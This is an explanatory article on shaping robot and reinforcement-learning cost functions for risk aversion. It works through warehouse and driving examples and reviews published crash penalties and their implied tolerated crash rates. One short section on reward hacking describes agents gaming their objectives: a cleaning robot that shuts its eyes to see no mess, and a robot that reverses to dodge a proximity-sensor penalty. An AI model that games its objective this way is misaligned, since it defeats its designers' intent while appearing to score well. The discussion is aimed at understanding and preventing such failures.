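# Making robots and learning agents risk-averse by shaping their cost function, and how it goes wrong

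## What it means to make an agent risk-averse by shaping its cost

Cost shaping means changing the number that a robot or learning program minimises, so that it behaves differently. Designers often do this to make a machine cautious, so that it accepts a slightly slower or more expensive routine in return for fewer disasters. They use it in optimal control, where engineers compute a way of acting from a model of the system, and in reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) finds one by trial and error. Both fields express the goal as a number, which designers can change if they don't like the resulting behaviour. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) warned that this freedom can produce a robot that acts irrationally.

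### The total cost and its tail

At each moment, a delivery robot in a warehouse is in some state, which includes whatever affects what happens next, such as its position, its speed and the parcel it carries. The robot picks an action, such as turning left, and moves to a new state that depends partly on chance, since a worker may step out or a pallet may jut into the lane. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state or, more generally, to everything that has happened so far. Each step has a cost, and the total cost is the sum over the whole run. Researchers in reinforcement learning usually speak of reward, which is cost with the sign reversed, so maximising reward is the same problem as minimising cost.

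Because of chance, the same policy can produce different total costs, and the probabilities of those totals form a distribution. The tail of that distribution is the worst fraction alpha of outcomes, such as the worst 1%.

Suppose the robot is at a junction with two routes to its destination. The aisle costs 4 on an ordinary run, but with probability 0.001 the robot collides with something there and the run costs 200 in total. The corridor is longer and always costs 7. The expected cost of the aisle is 0.999 × 4 + 0.001 × 200 = 4.196, so a risk-neutral robot, which ranks policies only by expected total cost, takes the aisle.

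Minimizing average cost can allow rare disasters because many small savings can outweigh one large loss. Over a thousand trips, the aisle saves 3 on about 999 of them, or 2,997, and loses 193 on the remaining one. This reasoning is sound if 200 covers all the harm of a collision and the owner cares only about the yearly total. Many people would not reason this way about safety, though. Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger in a driverless car would be content to hear that, on average, the car does not crash. Wang and Chapman (2021), in their survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, fault the risk-neutral approach for ignoring every feature of the cost distribution except its mean.

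The traditional alternative is to judge each policy by its worst possible outcome. Here it favours the corridor, whose worst-case cost is 7 rather than 200. But a worst-case rule ignores probability. Suppose the corridor also has a one-in-a-billion chance of a collision costing 200. Both routes now have the same worst case, and if leaving the parcel undelivered costs 20, the rule keeps the robot in the depot for ever. Majumdar and Pavone make the same point with a car that must never crash and therefore never leaves the garage.

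Majumdar and Pavone accept expected cost where the distribution has no long tail, and the worst case for low-level control such as keeping a vehicle on a planned path. Wang and Chapman say worst-case design has been very successful in aerospace, where engineers can often put firm bounds on disturbances. Most of the interesting cases fall between these extremes. Wang and Chapman call a person or an algorithm risk-averse if it prefers cost distributions whose features reflect a desire to reduce harm. The definition is deliberately loose because the features that matter depend on the application.

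### Cost function hacking

The obvious way to get a robot into that middle ground is to keep minimising an expected cost but assign higher costs to bad events. Majumdar and Pavone grant that this makes the robot somewhat sensitive to the tail, but object that it "can quickly turn into an exercise in 'cost function hacking'", a phrase they don't define. They add that careless shaping can lead to irrational behaviour, and cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a long catalogue of ways machine learning systems cause accidents, without saying which part they mean.

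A working definition of cost function hacking that fits the remark is the designer's repeated, ad hoc adjustment of the cost until the behaviour looks right.

In the warehouse, the designer doesn't want the robot to use the aisle, so they raise the collision cost from 200 to 1,000. The aisle's expected cost rises to 4.996, but the robot still takes it. At 3,000 the expected cost is 6.996 and the route is the same. At 3,100 it is 7.096, the robot switches to the corridor, and the designer stops. The designer settled on 3,100 because it was the first value they tried that produced the desired route at this junction. Nobody asked the owner how much they would pay to avoid a small chance of a collision, so 3,100 doesn't measure that, and it doesn't measure the harm of a collision, which is still 200.

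The tuned charge can make the robot too cautious in a new setting. Suppose the robot moves to a crowded building where every route costs 4 and carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of collision, and an undelivered parcel still costs 20. By the true cost, the part that measures outcomes people care about, a trip has an expected cost of 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 200 = 5.96, so it is well worth making. Under the tuned charge the expected cost is 34.96, and the robot stays in the depot. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe the general mechanism, in which a designer makes sure the reward gives the right behaviour in the scenarios they think of, and the agent then meets a new one. They propose treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the setting in which the designer wrote it.

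There is good evidence that designers work like this. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined published work on reinforcement learning for driverless cars. In all eight cases where researchers described their process, they had written a weighted sum and then adjusted weights or terms by hand until the learned policy satisfied them. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 92% said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Both samples are small, and the second includes only people willing to answer a survey about reward design, but the findings agree closely.

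Booth and colleagues also gave 30 experts a grid world of at most a few dozen squares, in which an agent must drink before it can eat. Each expert chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward function to train the best agent they could. 68% overfit the reward, meaning that it worked with their own algorithm and settings but did worse with others, and 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the intended one. Part of the reason, according to Booth and colleagues' analysis, is that the experts used reward to grade each move, whereas the algorithm adds up the grades over the whole run, so a penalty that looks sensible at each step can add up to an unintended total.

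Engineers routinely revise what they build, so iteration is not necessarily the fault. Amodei and colleagues allow that in relatively simple systems a designer can often correct a bad objective during development without much harm. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a loop of proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating the behaviour and revising the reward, with a language model often doing the proposing and revising. It reports that rewards produced this way typically far surpass those written by people. But the designer needs a good standard for checking each round. If the designer has written down beforehand how much extra cost the owner will bear to avoid a given chance of collision, they can tell when a round misses that target. "Looks right" is a poor standard for risk because collisions are rare. Someone who watches a hundred runs through the aisle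 has about a 90% chance of seeing none.

### How it differs from reward hacking

Cost function hacking, in which the designer changes the objective, differs from reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues use "reward hacking" for an agent that finds an easy way to score well on the written objective while defeating the designer's intent, such as a cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and shuts its eyes.

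Cost shaping and gaming can each happen without the other. The robot that stays in the depot under the charge of 3,100 exploits no loophole, because it is minimising exactly what the designer wrote. An agent can also game an objective that its designer never changed.

But adding penalties can lead an agent to exploit them. Suppose our designer adds a small penalty whenever the front sensor detects an object within half a metre, as an easily computed proxy for danger. A learning agent may discover that it can avoid the penalty by driving backwards down the aisle. The designer could then penalise reversing, and so on, but each patch is another proxy that the agent might satisfy without being safer. DeepMind (2020), in a post on what it calls specification gaming, also attributes such behaviour to a misspecified task and notes that the learning algorithm may be working perfectly well.

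Majumdar and Pavone call the behaviour they worry about irrational, while Amodei and colleagues, whom they cite, describe the behaviour that follows from reward hacking as "coherent but unanticipated". Both descriptions can be true of one robot, since the reversing robot's behaviour is sensible under its written cost but absurd given what its owner wants. Elsewhere in their paper, Majumdar and Pavone also use "irrational" in a stricter sense, for a robot that prefers a plan that costs at least as much as another in every possible outcome. A badly chosen formula is enough to cause this, even without a loophole.

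### Two uses of the word "shaping"

Much confusion comes from the fact that designers add terms to a cost for two quite different purposes.

One purpose of altering the cost is to change which policy is best. The charge of 3,100 does this by making the corridor better than the aisle, which is better under the true cost. Risk aversion always has this purpose, because a designer who wants caution wants to change the ranking of policies.

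The other purpose of shaping is to help the agent find the policy that is already best under the original cost. If a robot knows nothing of the building and gets a charge or a credit only at the end of a run, it may wander for a very long time before it delivers anything, and so learn nothing. The designer might then subtract a little cost for every metre of progress. Booth and colleagues cite a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell showing that added terms of the right form leave the best policy unchanged. They also warn that ad hoc terms usually do not have that form and are likely to change the best policy. Sutton and Barto's textbook advises that a reward should specify what to achieve and not how, though Booth and colleagues note that the same book adds an exploration bonus to the reward of one of its own agents.

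An added cost term may change the objective or only help the agent learn. It changes the objective, whatever the designer intended, if it would change the policy chosen by a solver with unlimited time and a perfect model, because such a solver needs no help with learning. Without this distinction, a trained robot's behavior is hard to interpret. A robot may avoid the aisle because the collision penalty made the aisle worse, or because rewards for progress happened to draw it into the corridor early in training and it never tried the aisle enough to learn its cost.

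### Where risk aversion can enter

A designer who does want to change the objective has four main places to do it.

| Where it enters | What the agent minimises | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of each step | The expected sum of the true costs plus extra charges | A charge for every second spent within half a metre of a shelf |
| A function of the total | The expected value of a curved function of the total cost | A function under which one run costing 200 counts for more than fifty runs costing 4 |
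| A risk metric | One number computed from the whole distribution of the total cost | The average plus a multiple of the variance, or the average over the worst 1% of runs (Conditional Value at Risk, or CVaR) |
| A limit | The expected total cost, among policies that respect a cap | The cheapest route with a collision probability below 1 in 2,000 |

The entries overlap a little. Expected cost and the worst case are both risk metrics, at opposite ends of the scale, and the expected value of a curved function is also one in a broad sense. The entries differ in whether the designer has to choose an added penalty, a curve, a way of summarising a distribution, or a threshold.

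The table also shows an ambiguity in Majumdar and Pavone's warning. Their cost function assigns one number to each complete outcome, and they compare shaping it to expected utility theory, in which economists model a cautious person by applying a curved function to the value of outcomes. That corresponds to the second row. People who tune driving rewards by hand mostly work in the first row, on costs that add up step by step. The warning covers both, but the two kinds of shaping can fail for different reasons.

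Current systems often mix the approaches. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026) describes a planner for robots that explore hazardous places. The planner scores each candidate path by the information the robot should gain, minus a weight times a function of the probability that the robot fails on the way. One setting of the function makes the penalty proportional to that probability, and a weight of zero removes the penalty. The penalty changes how the planner ranks paths but not the robot's estimate of the hazard, so a reviewer can examine the estimate and the attitude to risk separately.

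*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte, Majumdar, Pavone and colleagues, 2017) offers some evidence that it matters which row a designer picks, and that tuning ordinary costs may not be enough to imitate the other rows. Ten people drove a simulated car behind an erratic leader, trying to follow closely without hitting it. The researchers fitted two models to each driver. The first assumed that the driver minimised an expected cost and learned only the weights on its features. The second learned a risk metric as well as the weights. For one cautious driver, the two models had similar weights on three of the four features that mattered most, yet the model with a risk metric cut the error in predicting the distance between the cars by 22%. For a driver who was close to risk-neutral, the gain was 2.6%.

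The result has limits. The richer model contains the simpler one as a special case, so it had more freedom to fit the data, although the researchers measured the errors on driving held out from the fitting. The direct comparison of weights covers only two drivers. The simpler model could reweight a fixed set of features but could not apply a nonlinear function to the total cost, so the experiment tests only the first row of the table, not the second.

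## Writing down the risk preference before choosing weights

The warehouse designer's collision charge of 3,100 implies a risk preference that nobody stated. At that charge, the aisle's saving of 3 per trip balances the risk when the chance of a collision is 3 in 3,096, or 1 in 1,032. The designer has committed the owner to accepting 3 extra per trip to avoid any risk above that level. If asked, the owner might have set the threshold at 1 in 200 or 1 in 50,000.

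A designer can instead list the outcomes that matter, put them on one scale, ask the owner which gambles they would accept, and calculate the penalty from the answers.

### Outcomes and their unit

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues list eight things that a driving objective should probably cover: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car. They examined ten published reward functions and judged that each omitted at least one. The agent gets no penalty for neglecting an omitted outcome, so it will sacrifice that outcome for any gain, however small. The list also depends on whose outcomes count, since passengers, manufacturers, regulators and pedestrians want different things. Knox and colleagues expect the right weights to vary by region,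 and even by context for the same car.

Measuring an outcome can be as hard as naming it. Designers often score progress as the fraction of the route completed. A service that always drops its passengers halfway then gets the same average score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though most people would much prefer the second. A better measure would be the value to the passenger of reaching a given place, but the car rarely has the information to tell whether someone is going to the chemist for urgent medicine or for a snack.

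The outcomes then need a common unit. A designer who adds up metres, seconds and collisions has to invent weights for them. Knox and colleagues suggest using money, measured as the expected change in net profit summed over everyone the trip affects. Governments already put a price on some of the hardest items. The value of a statistical life converts a small reduction in the risk of death into money, and the US Department of Transportation put it at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose a completed trip of 10 km is worth $20 in total to everyone it affects. One death then cancels the benefit of 580,000 trips, so driving breaks even at one death every 5.8 million km. People who dispute the $20 or the $11.6 million know what each figure stands for, which was not true of the 3,100.

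Other outcomes are hard to price. Breaking a traffic law may lead to a fine, an hour with the police or time in prison, and enforcement has costs for other people too. A car that brakes late frightens its passengers even if nothing happens. Surveys would capture that fear only roughly, so Knox and colleagues wonder whether repeat use of the service would be a better measure. When they wrote, they knew of no driving system that optimised a financial objective.

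Using money also has two deeper problems. Summing over all stakeholders allows a gain to passengers to cancel harm to a pedestrian who never agreed to the trip. Expected profit is also an average, so a robot that maximises it is risk-neutral in dollars. People who buy insurance pay more than their average loss to avoid a disaster. An owner who is similarly averse to collisions has to specify that separately, most naturally as preferences between gambles.

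### From acceptable gambles to a penalty

Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, assigns each outcome a number, called its utility, so that ranking gambles by average utility reproduces a consistent person's choices. Reinforcement learning has the same structure. The total reward of a run is its utility, and each policy is a gamble over runs.

The theory rests on a few axioms, which are conditions that consistent choices must meet. The important one here is continuity. Given a bad outcome, a middling one and a good one, it requires some probability p at which the person is indifferent between the middling outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the good outcome with probability p and the bad one otherwise. Someone who holds that no benefit could justify any chance of a crash rejects this axiom. But that person could never let anyone drive, because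 every trip carries some chance of a crash. Most people do drive, and some stay at home in a storm, which suggests that they accept the risk up to some threshold.

For a car, the middling outcome is to stay parked (idle), the good one is a completed trip and the bad one is a crash. Writing G for the total reward of a run, where higher is better, the indifference point is the p that solves

G(idle) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

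which gives

p = (G(idle) − G(crash)) / (G(success) − G(crash)).

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) gives an example in which a safe trip scores 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A driver who succeeds nine times in ten and crashes once averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the dangerous driver outscores the parked car. Driving and parking have the same average score when the driver's success rate is 50/60, or 0.833.

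A probability per trip is hard to judge, so Knox and colleagues convert it to a distance. At the indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for each trip that ends in a crash. They assume the crash happens halfway through the trip, so the distance per crash is (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) times the length of a trip. With p = 0.833 and a trip of 10 km, the distance is 5.5 × 10 = 55 km. Driving is therefore worthwhile under this objective for a car that averages more than 55 km per crash, even though the objective looked fairly strict in making a crash five times as bad as a completed trip is good.

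The designer can also calculate the penalty from the preference. Suppose the owner would rather keep the car parked than let it crash more than once per million km. A million km is 100,000 trip lengths, so the car must complete 99,999.5 trips for each crash. With parking valued at 0, the crash penalty is the value of a successful trip multiplied by 99,999.5, which comes to 999,995, compared with 50 in the example.

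The indifference point is the crash probability above which driving stops being worthwhile. It doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash, since a good learner will drive more safely than that whenever doing so sacrifices little reward. But the same numbers also determine how much extra risk is acceptable for a small gain. A crash turns a 10 into a −50, so a shortcut worth 0.1 to the passenger is worth taking only if it adds less than 1 in 600 to the chance of a crash. With the penalty at a million, the added chance must be below about 1 in 10 million.

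One question about a gamble is enough to set the collision penalty, and a second question checks it. Suppose the warehouse owner prefers the aisle to the corridor as long as the chance of a collision is below 1 in 2,000. That implies a penalty of 4 + 3 × 2,000 = 6,004. The designer then asks about a day when the corridor is shut and an undelivered parcel costs 20. The owner would leave the parcel if the risk were above 1 in 1,000, which implies a penalty of 4 + 16 × 1,000 = 16,004. No single penalty fits both answers. The 20 may be wrong, since both answers would give 6,004 if an undelivered parcel really cost 10. Or the owner may reconsider on hearing that a penalty of 6,004 would mean sending the robot out at any risk up to 1 in 375. Asking both questions lets the designer find the conflict before training anything.

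Singh and colleagues review evidence going back to the 1950s that expected utility describes human choices poorly. In one famous case, people can bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls or on one whose mixture they don't know. They prefer the first urn whether red or black pays, and no single guess about the second urn's mixture can explain both choices. A designer who asks about "a small risk" may therefore get a different answer from one who names the odds. Singh and colleagues also cite a theorem by Rabin showing that, under expected utility, slight caution over moderate losses implies absurdly strong caution over large ones. It is therefore safer to ask about stakes close to the real ones than to extrapolate from small bets.

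Once the owner has ranked some gambles, the designer can score a candidate reward against the list. Muslimani and colleagues do this with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, a number between −1 and 1. It rises with each pair of gambles that the person and the reward rank the same way and falls with each pair they rank oppositely. The researchers gave the coefficient to 11 reinforcement learning practitioners who had to choose among reward functions for the grid world where an agent must drink before it can eat. When the practitioners had it, their rate of picking a reward that trained a good policy rose by 41%.

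The coefficient treats all pairs equally, though. In the driving example, suppose a person ranks the parked car above the driver who crashes one time in ten, and otherwise agrees with the reward. Five of the six pairs match and one doesn't, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. That looks good, but the mismatched pair is the one that matters for safety, so a designer should check the mismatched pairs as well as the score.

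### What published driving rewards imply

Knox and colleagues applied these checks to papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They collected 19, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues, chose 10 to study in detail, and wrote to the researchers for missing information. Collisions were impossible in one of the 10, which left 9 for the calculation.

"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" first compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions scored the crashing car higher. One of the seven was published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It gave 1 point for each metre of progress and subtracted at most 0.00002 for collision damage, so on a 1 km trip the crashing car scored about 501 and the parked car 0.

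Knox and colleagues calculated the indifference point for the two rewards that passed. The first, for a car moving among pedestrians, had p = 0.96, with an indifference point of one collision every 1.02 km. The second, for crossing intersections with a blocked view, had an indifference point of one collision every 0.11 km. For comparison, they estimated the distance between police-reported collisions for American drivers aged 16 and 17, then assumed that drunk drivers of that age had 37 times the crash risk. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers.

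The exact distances are less reliable than the general result. Knox and colleagues had to guess some trip lengths, and they ignored discounting (giving later rewards less weight), although nearly all the papers used it. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where a crash hurts nobody. The car among pedestrians averages about 1.4 metres per second, so its collisions are hardly comparable with those that police record. The published calculation for that car also contains an error. The printed score for a crash is −516, but p = 0.96 follows from a score of about −2,342, which the reward formula gives at the assumed speed. These problems are far too small to account for a 2,000-fold gap.

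The calculation for the intersection reward also shows that the time limit, which few designers would connect with crashes, can change the attitude to risk. The reward subtracts 0.01 per 0.2-second step, so a car that stays parked until the 20-second limit loses 1. Where the view was blocked, the limit was 60 seconds, so a parked car would lose 3. If nothing else changed, the break-even distance would fall from 110 metres to about 47.

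All of these papers are at least four years old. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) repeats the warning about risk tolerance and cites a larger survey by Abouelazm and colleagues as confirmation. It reports the survey's finding that most driving rewards combine separate terms into one number and so lose their order of importance. That finding describes how designers build rewards but doesn't show how many crashes the newer ones tolerate.

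Some newer papers report enough numbers for a rough answer. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers driving through intersections, *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) covers city streets, and *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) trains simulated drivers against one another. The table counts only their rewards for arriving and colliding, and gives a parked car a value of 0.

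| Reward | Arrival | Collision | Share of trips that can end in a collision before parking scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* | +100 | −50 | 67% |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, with another vehicle | +25 | −10 | 71% |
| The same, with a pedestrian or cyclist | +25 | −15 | 63% |
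| *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* | +1 | −0.75 | 57% |

These percentages are crude, because the first two rewards also contain terms that accumulate during the trip. The intersection reward, for instance, penalizes distance from the destination at every step, which makes waiting worse, and rewards staying close to a reference line, which may make waiting better. Both papers also describe methods for controlling risk, so the trained cars may drive far more safely than the reward alone implies. In the intersection paper, only a baseline used for comparison has a penalty for getting too close to other vehicles. Still, under the reward alone, hitting a cyclist on every second trip scores better than staying at home.

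The simulated drivers have a different problem, because their run continues after a collision. A driver that hits another car once and then reaches its goal scores 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, more than a driver that never moves. These drivers serve as traffic in a simulator, so this matters less than it would in a real car.

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask (2026) draws each simulated driver's collision weight at random between 0 and 1 and gives it to the driver as an input, to get a varied population. At a weight of 1 and a speed of 10 metres per second, a collision subtracts 2 from the reward and each waypoint reached adds 0.25, so eight waypoints offset a crash. At a weight near 0, a crash carries almost no penalty. Anyone who put such a model on a road would have to choose a weight, and the indifference point would give them a basis for choosing it.

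*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area, the whole stretch scores −5. Progress within a stretch therefore can't offset a crash, whereas in the CARLA reward it could. The risk tolerance still depends on the score for a clean stretch. If a clean stretch scored 5, driving for a single stretch would break even with standing still at a 50% chance of a crash. If it scored 20, the break-even chance would be 80%. A crash also loses any reward the car would have received later, so its full penalty depends on the rest of the trip.

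So the size of a crash penalty means little by itself. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) gives −3,000 as a typical collision penalty and adds a reward for each step without a collision. If each step lasted a tenth of a second and earned a reward of 1, five minutes of collision-free driving would offset the penalty for one crash.

A collision rate is also hard to interpret without the indifference point. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) reports that a risk-aware reward cut collisions in dense traffic to 38.8% of runs, from about 62% under two simpler versions. The remaining crashes could mean that the learning algorithm failed to find safer driving that would have earned more reward, or that the reward made crashing that often worthwhile. A designer who knows the break-even crash rate can tell which, and the two problems need different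 fixes.

Reviewers may find it harder to identify the crash weight in current systems. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, describes rewards that combine collisions, off-road driving, progress and comfort into one score, and others that a neural network has learned from data. Both checks still work, because they only need the total scores for a crash, a parked car and a safe trip.

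### The car that refuses to move

The obvious objection to a crash penalty of a million is that the agent will learn to stay parked, because beginners crash often. If a crash scores −50, a learner that crashes on one trip in ten still gains by driving. If a crash scores minus a million, the learner gains only once it crashes on fewer than one trip in 100,000, and it can't get that good without driving. On this view, a lenient penalty is necessary in practice because it keeps the agent driving long enough to gather experience.

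Knox and colleagues reply that the objection confuses the task with the learning. A car that drives badly ought to stay parked, so the agent's behavior is right for its current skill. A penalty low enough to keep this learner moving will be too low once it improves, and the designer would have to keep raising it. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive reasonably well. Alternatively, the designer can fix the true penalty at the owner's level and train with a smaller one that rises to the true value as the agent improves.

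This seems right in principle, but whether it works in practice is still an open question, and Knox and colleagues list a demonstration as future work. If a designer can't get an agent to learn under the true penalty, the problem is with training, and permanently lowering the penalty would hide it.

### Learning the preference from people

Asking people about gambles takes time, and their answers may not match what they do, so some researchers infer risk preferences from behaviour instead. In Singh and colleagues' driving game, about a minute of data from each of the ten drivers was enough to fit a model of that driver's attitude to risk.

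To make this inference, the researchers assume that each driver minimises a risk metric from one family, which runs from the average cost to the worst case. They also assume the driver knows how the cars respond to the controls and what the car in front might do, but not how likely each manoeuvre is. In this family, a cautious driver acts as if minimising the average cost under the most pessimistic of several sets of odds. So the model can't distinguish a driver who dislikes risk from one who merely doubts the odds. A designer may want to treat the two differently, because better information about the odds would reassure only the second.

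It also matters whose preference is used. A collision in a simulator hurts nobody, so people may take chances there that they wouldn't take on a road. Driving data looks much the same whether a driver follows too closely out of inattention or because they accept the danger. Even a perfect model of ten drivers would only describe how they drive, and a fleet owner might want something stricter.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence, assuming that it probably produces good behaviour in the settings the designer had in mind. Two rewards that lead to the same behaviour in those settings are therefore equally plausible, whichever one the designer wrote. In their grid-world test, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map also had lava on 5% of its squares. A robot that took the written reward literally could drive into the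 lava. With inverse reward design, the penalty for lava remained uncertain because the training map gave no information about it, and the robot planned for the worst of the rewards that were still plausible. It mostly avoided the lava, even when the designer had no way to label it, but did less well when the reward was computed from a terrain classifier's output instead of the raw observations.

In those tests, the researchers picked the written rewards themselves, sometimes at random, so the results can't show that real designers make the mistakes the method assumes. The method also considers only rewards that are weighted sums of features. And it makes the robot wary of anything unfamiliar, including things people would want it to find, such as a pot of gold. That caution comes from doubt about what the designer meant, so it doesn't show what chance of a collision the owner would accept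 when everyone agrees on how bad a collision is.

A designer whose robot plans for the worst plausible reward also has to decide what counts as zero. For a robot that maximises an average, adding the same constant to every option's score under one possible reward changes nothing. But suppose the designer sets the scale so that the second of two options always scores 0. A robot planning for the worst case will then choose the second unless the first is better under every reward it considers possible. If the first always scored 0 instead, the robot would favour the first in the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, including the robot's starting position and its typical behaviour on the training map, and typical behaviour worked best. They suspect that the right choice depends on the situation. A designer who learns the preference from data still has to decide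 what doing nothing is worth, as in the driving example.

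## Why penalising each step is not the same as disliking risk in the total

Once the designer has written down the owner's risk preference, they need a formula that produces it. Applying a curve to the total cost could do this, but a robot's software adds up costs one step at a time, so it is easier to apply the curve to each step's cost and leave the rest of the software unchanged. This doesn't make the robot cautious about its total cost, and it can make the robot spend more than it needs to even when nothing is uncertain.

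### Squaring the cost of each step

Suppose the designer squares each step's cost so that large costs weigh more. One route has five steps that cost 1 each, and another has a single step that costs 4, with no randomness on either. The squared costs total 5 on the five-step route and 16 on the one-step route, so the robot takes the five-step route, although that route's actual cost is 5 rather than 4. This is irrational in Majumdar and Pavone's strict sense, because the robot chooses a route that costs more in every possible outcome.

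Squaring each step's cost penalises costs concentrated in one step, whether or not they are risky. It also makes the robot's behaviour depend on how the software divides time. A cost of 4 logged in one step counts as 16, but the same cost logged as four steps of 1 counts as 4. If the controller runs twice as fast, the total squared cost of travel time halves, but a collision still happens in one step and counts as 200 squared. Collisions then weigh twice as heavily relative to delay.

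Squaring each step's cost can also miss risk in the total. Suppose two routes each pass through two doors, and each door adds a delay of 0 or 2 with even odds. On the first route, exactly one door is shut on any trip, so the total delay is always 2. On the second, a single switch controls both doors, so the total is either 0 or 4. A cautious owner would choose the first route, but the robot is indifferent, because each door has an average squared cost of 2 on either route. Any other per-step function would have the same problem. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the robot's score depends only on the odds at each door taken separately, and those odds are the same on both routes.

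| Plan | Total cost | Average sum of squared step costs | Average square of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps of 1 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| One step of 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| Alternating doors | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Linked doors | 0 or 4 | 4 | 8 |

Squaring the total ranks the two pairs correctly. The designer could also add a penalty to the linked doors by hand, but would first have to work out that they are the riskier pair, which the formula was supposed to determine.

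A convex penalty on each step (one that rises faster and faster) is right when the harm itself grows that way. The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so squared impact speed may be a fair measure of damage. It then belongs in the true cost and implies no attitude to risk. Applying a convex penalty to each step is also the same as applying it to the total when a run's whole cost arrives in one step, so a per-step penalty can look correct in a simple test and fail on longer runs.

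Some designers apply a nonlinear cost to each stretch of steps instead. *Efficient motion planning for problems lacking optimal substructure* (Salzman, Hou and Srinivasa, 2017) studies robots that may cross risk zones but should not stay in them long. Outside a zone, the cost is the length of the path. Inside, an unbroken stretch of length T costs e^T − 1, and T resets to zero when the robot leaves. A single stretch of length 2 costs 6.39, while two separate stretches of length 1 cost 3.44 together. This suits the paper's examples, such as a pursued robot that moves between hiding places, or an arm that should not keep a bottle out of its user's sight for long. It would not suit a zone where each second adds the same chance of a collision, because the robot could lower its cost by weaving in and out without becoming any safer.

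Nothing is random in that problem either, but the curve still makes planning harder. In one of their examples, the robot can reach a point inside the zone by a short path with 1.5 units of exposure, at a cost of 3.98, or by a long detour with 1 unit of exposure, at a cost of 4.72. The short path is better if the point is the destination. If the robot must go another half unit through the zone, the total cost is 6.89 by the short path and 6.48 by the detour, so the detour is better. Ordinary route-finding software keeps only the lowest-cost way of reaching each point, so it would have discarded the detour.

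Salzman and colleagues solve this by keeping one path for each place where the robot could have entered the zone. On two maps of sea voyages, their search took four to five times as long as an ordinary shortest-path search, but still only a fraction of a second. The extra computation is small because the penalty depends only on the current stretch in the zone. Applying a curve to the total requires the planner to store more information.

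### Why the best action depends on what has already gone wrong

Replacing every cost with its utility and running the usual planner does not correctly account for attitudes to risk, because the utility of a sum is generally not the sum of the utilities, or u(a + b) ≠ u(a) + u(b). Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Utility-Based Planning*, suspected that researchers had neglected attitudes to risk because they assumed the problem was easy and could be solved this way.

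In their example, costs are negative rewards and the utility is u(c) = −√(−c). Each extra unit of cost lowers utility by less than the one before, so the agent likes risk. The agent chooses between a sure −0.48 and a gamble that gives −0.10 or −1.00 with equal probability. Before the choice, it may already have incurred a cost of 0.10 or 1.00. The correct calculation adds this past cost to each outcome before applying the utility function.

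| How the agent evaluates the choice | Sure −0.48 | Gamble | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve applied to the total, after spending 0.10 | −0.762 | −0.748 | Gamble |
| Curve applied to the total, after spending 1.00 | −1.217 | −1.231 | Sure cost |
| Curve applied to this step alone | −0.693 | −0.658 | Gamble |

After accumulating a cost of 0.10, the agent should take the gamble, which brings its total to either 0.20 or 1.10. After accumulating 1.00, it should take the sure cost. The curve is nearly straight at high totals, so the agent is close to risk-neutral there, and the sure cost of 0.48 is lower than the gamble's average of 0.55. An agent that converts each cost to a utility separately gambles in both cases, which is wrong in the second.

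A risk-averse robot's choice can depend on how much cost it has already accumulated. Suppose it minimises the average square of its total cost, and it can either take a sure cost of 5 or flip a coin for a cost of 0 or 8. At the start of a run, the sure cost scores 25 and the coin flip 32, so it takes the sure cost. Once it has accumulated a cost of 10, the sure cost scores 225 and the coin flip 212, so it flips the coin. Other penalties can make the robot more cautious as its cost grows. If its battery dies at a total cost of 20, the coin flip is harmless at the start of the run. Once the total reaches 14, the coin flip drains the battery half the time, while the sure cost brings the total to only 19.

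Past losses can reasonably affect a decision when they change how much harm the next loss does, as in the battery example. Economists' usual advice to ignore sunk costs applies when past losses don't have this effect.

Accounting for past cost makes planning much harder. A standard planner stores one best action for each state, which is valid only if the best action doesn't depend on how the robot got there. Koenig and Simmons describe a correct method that lists every complete path, applies the curve to its total cost, and works backwards, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The usual alternative is to add the running total to the state.

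### What no per-step reward can do

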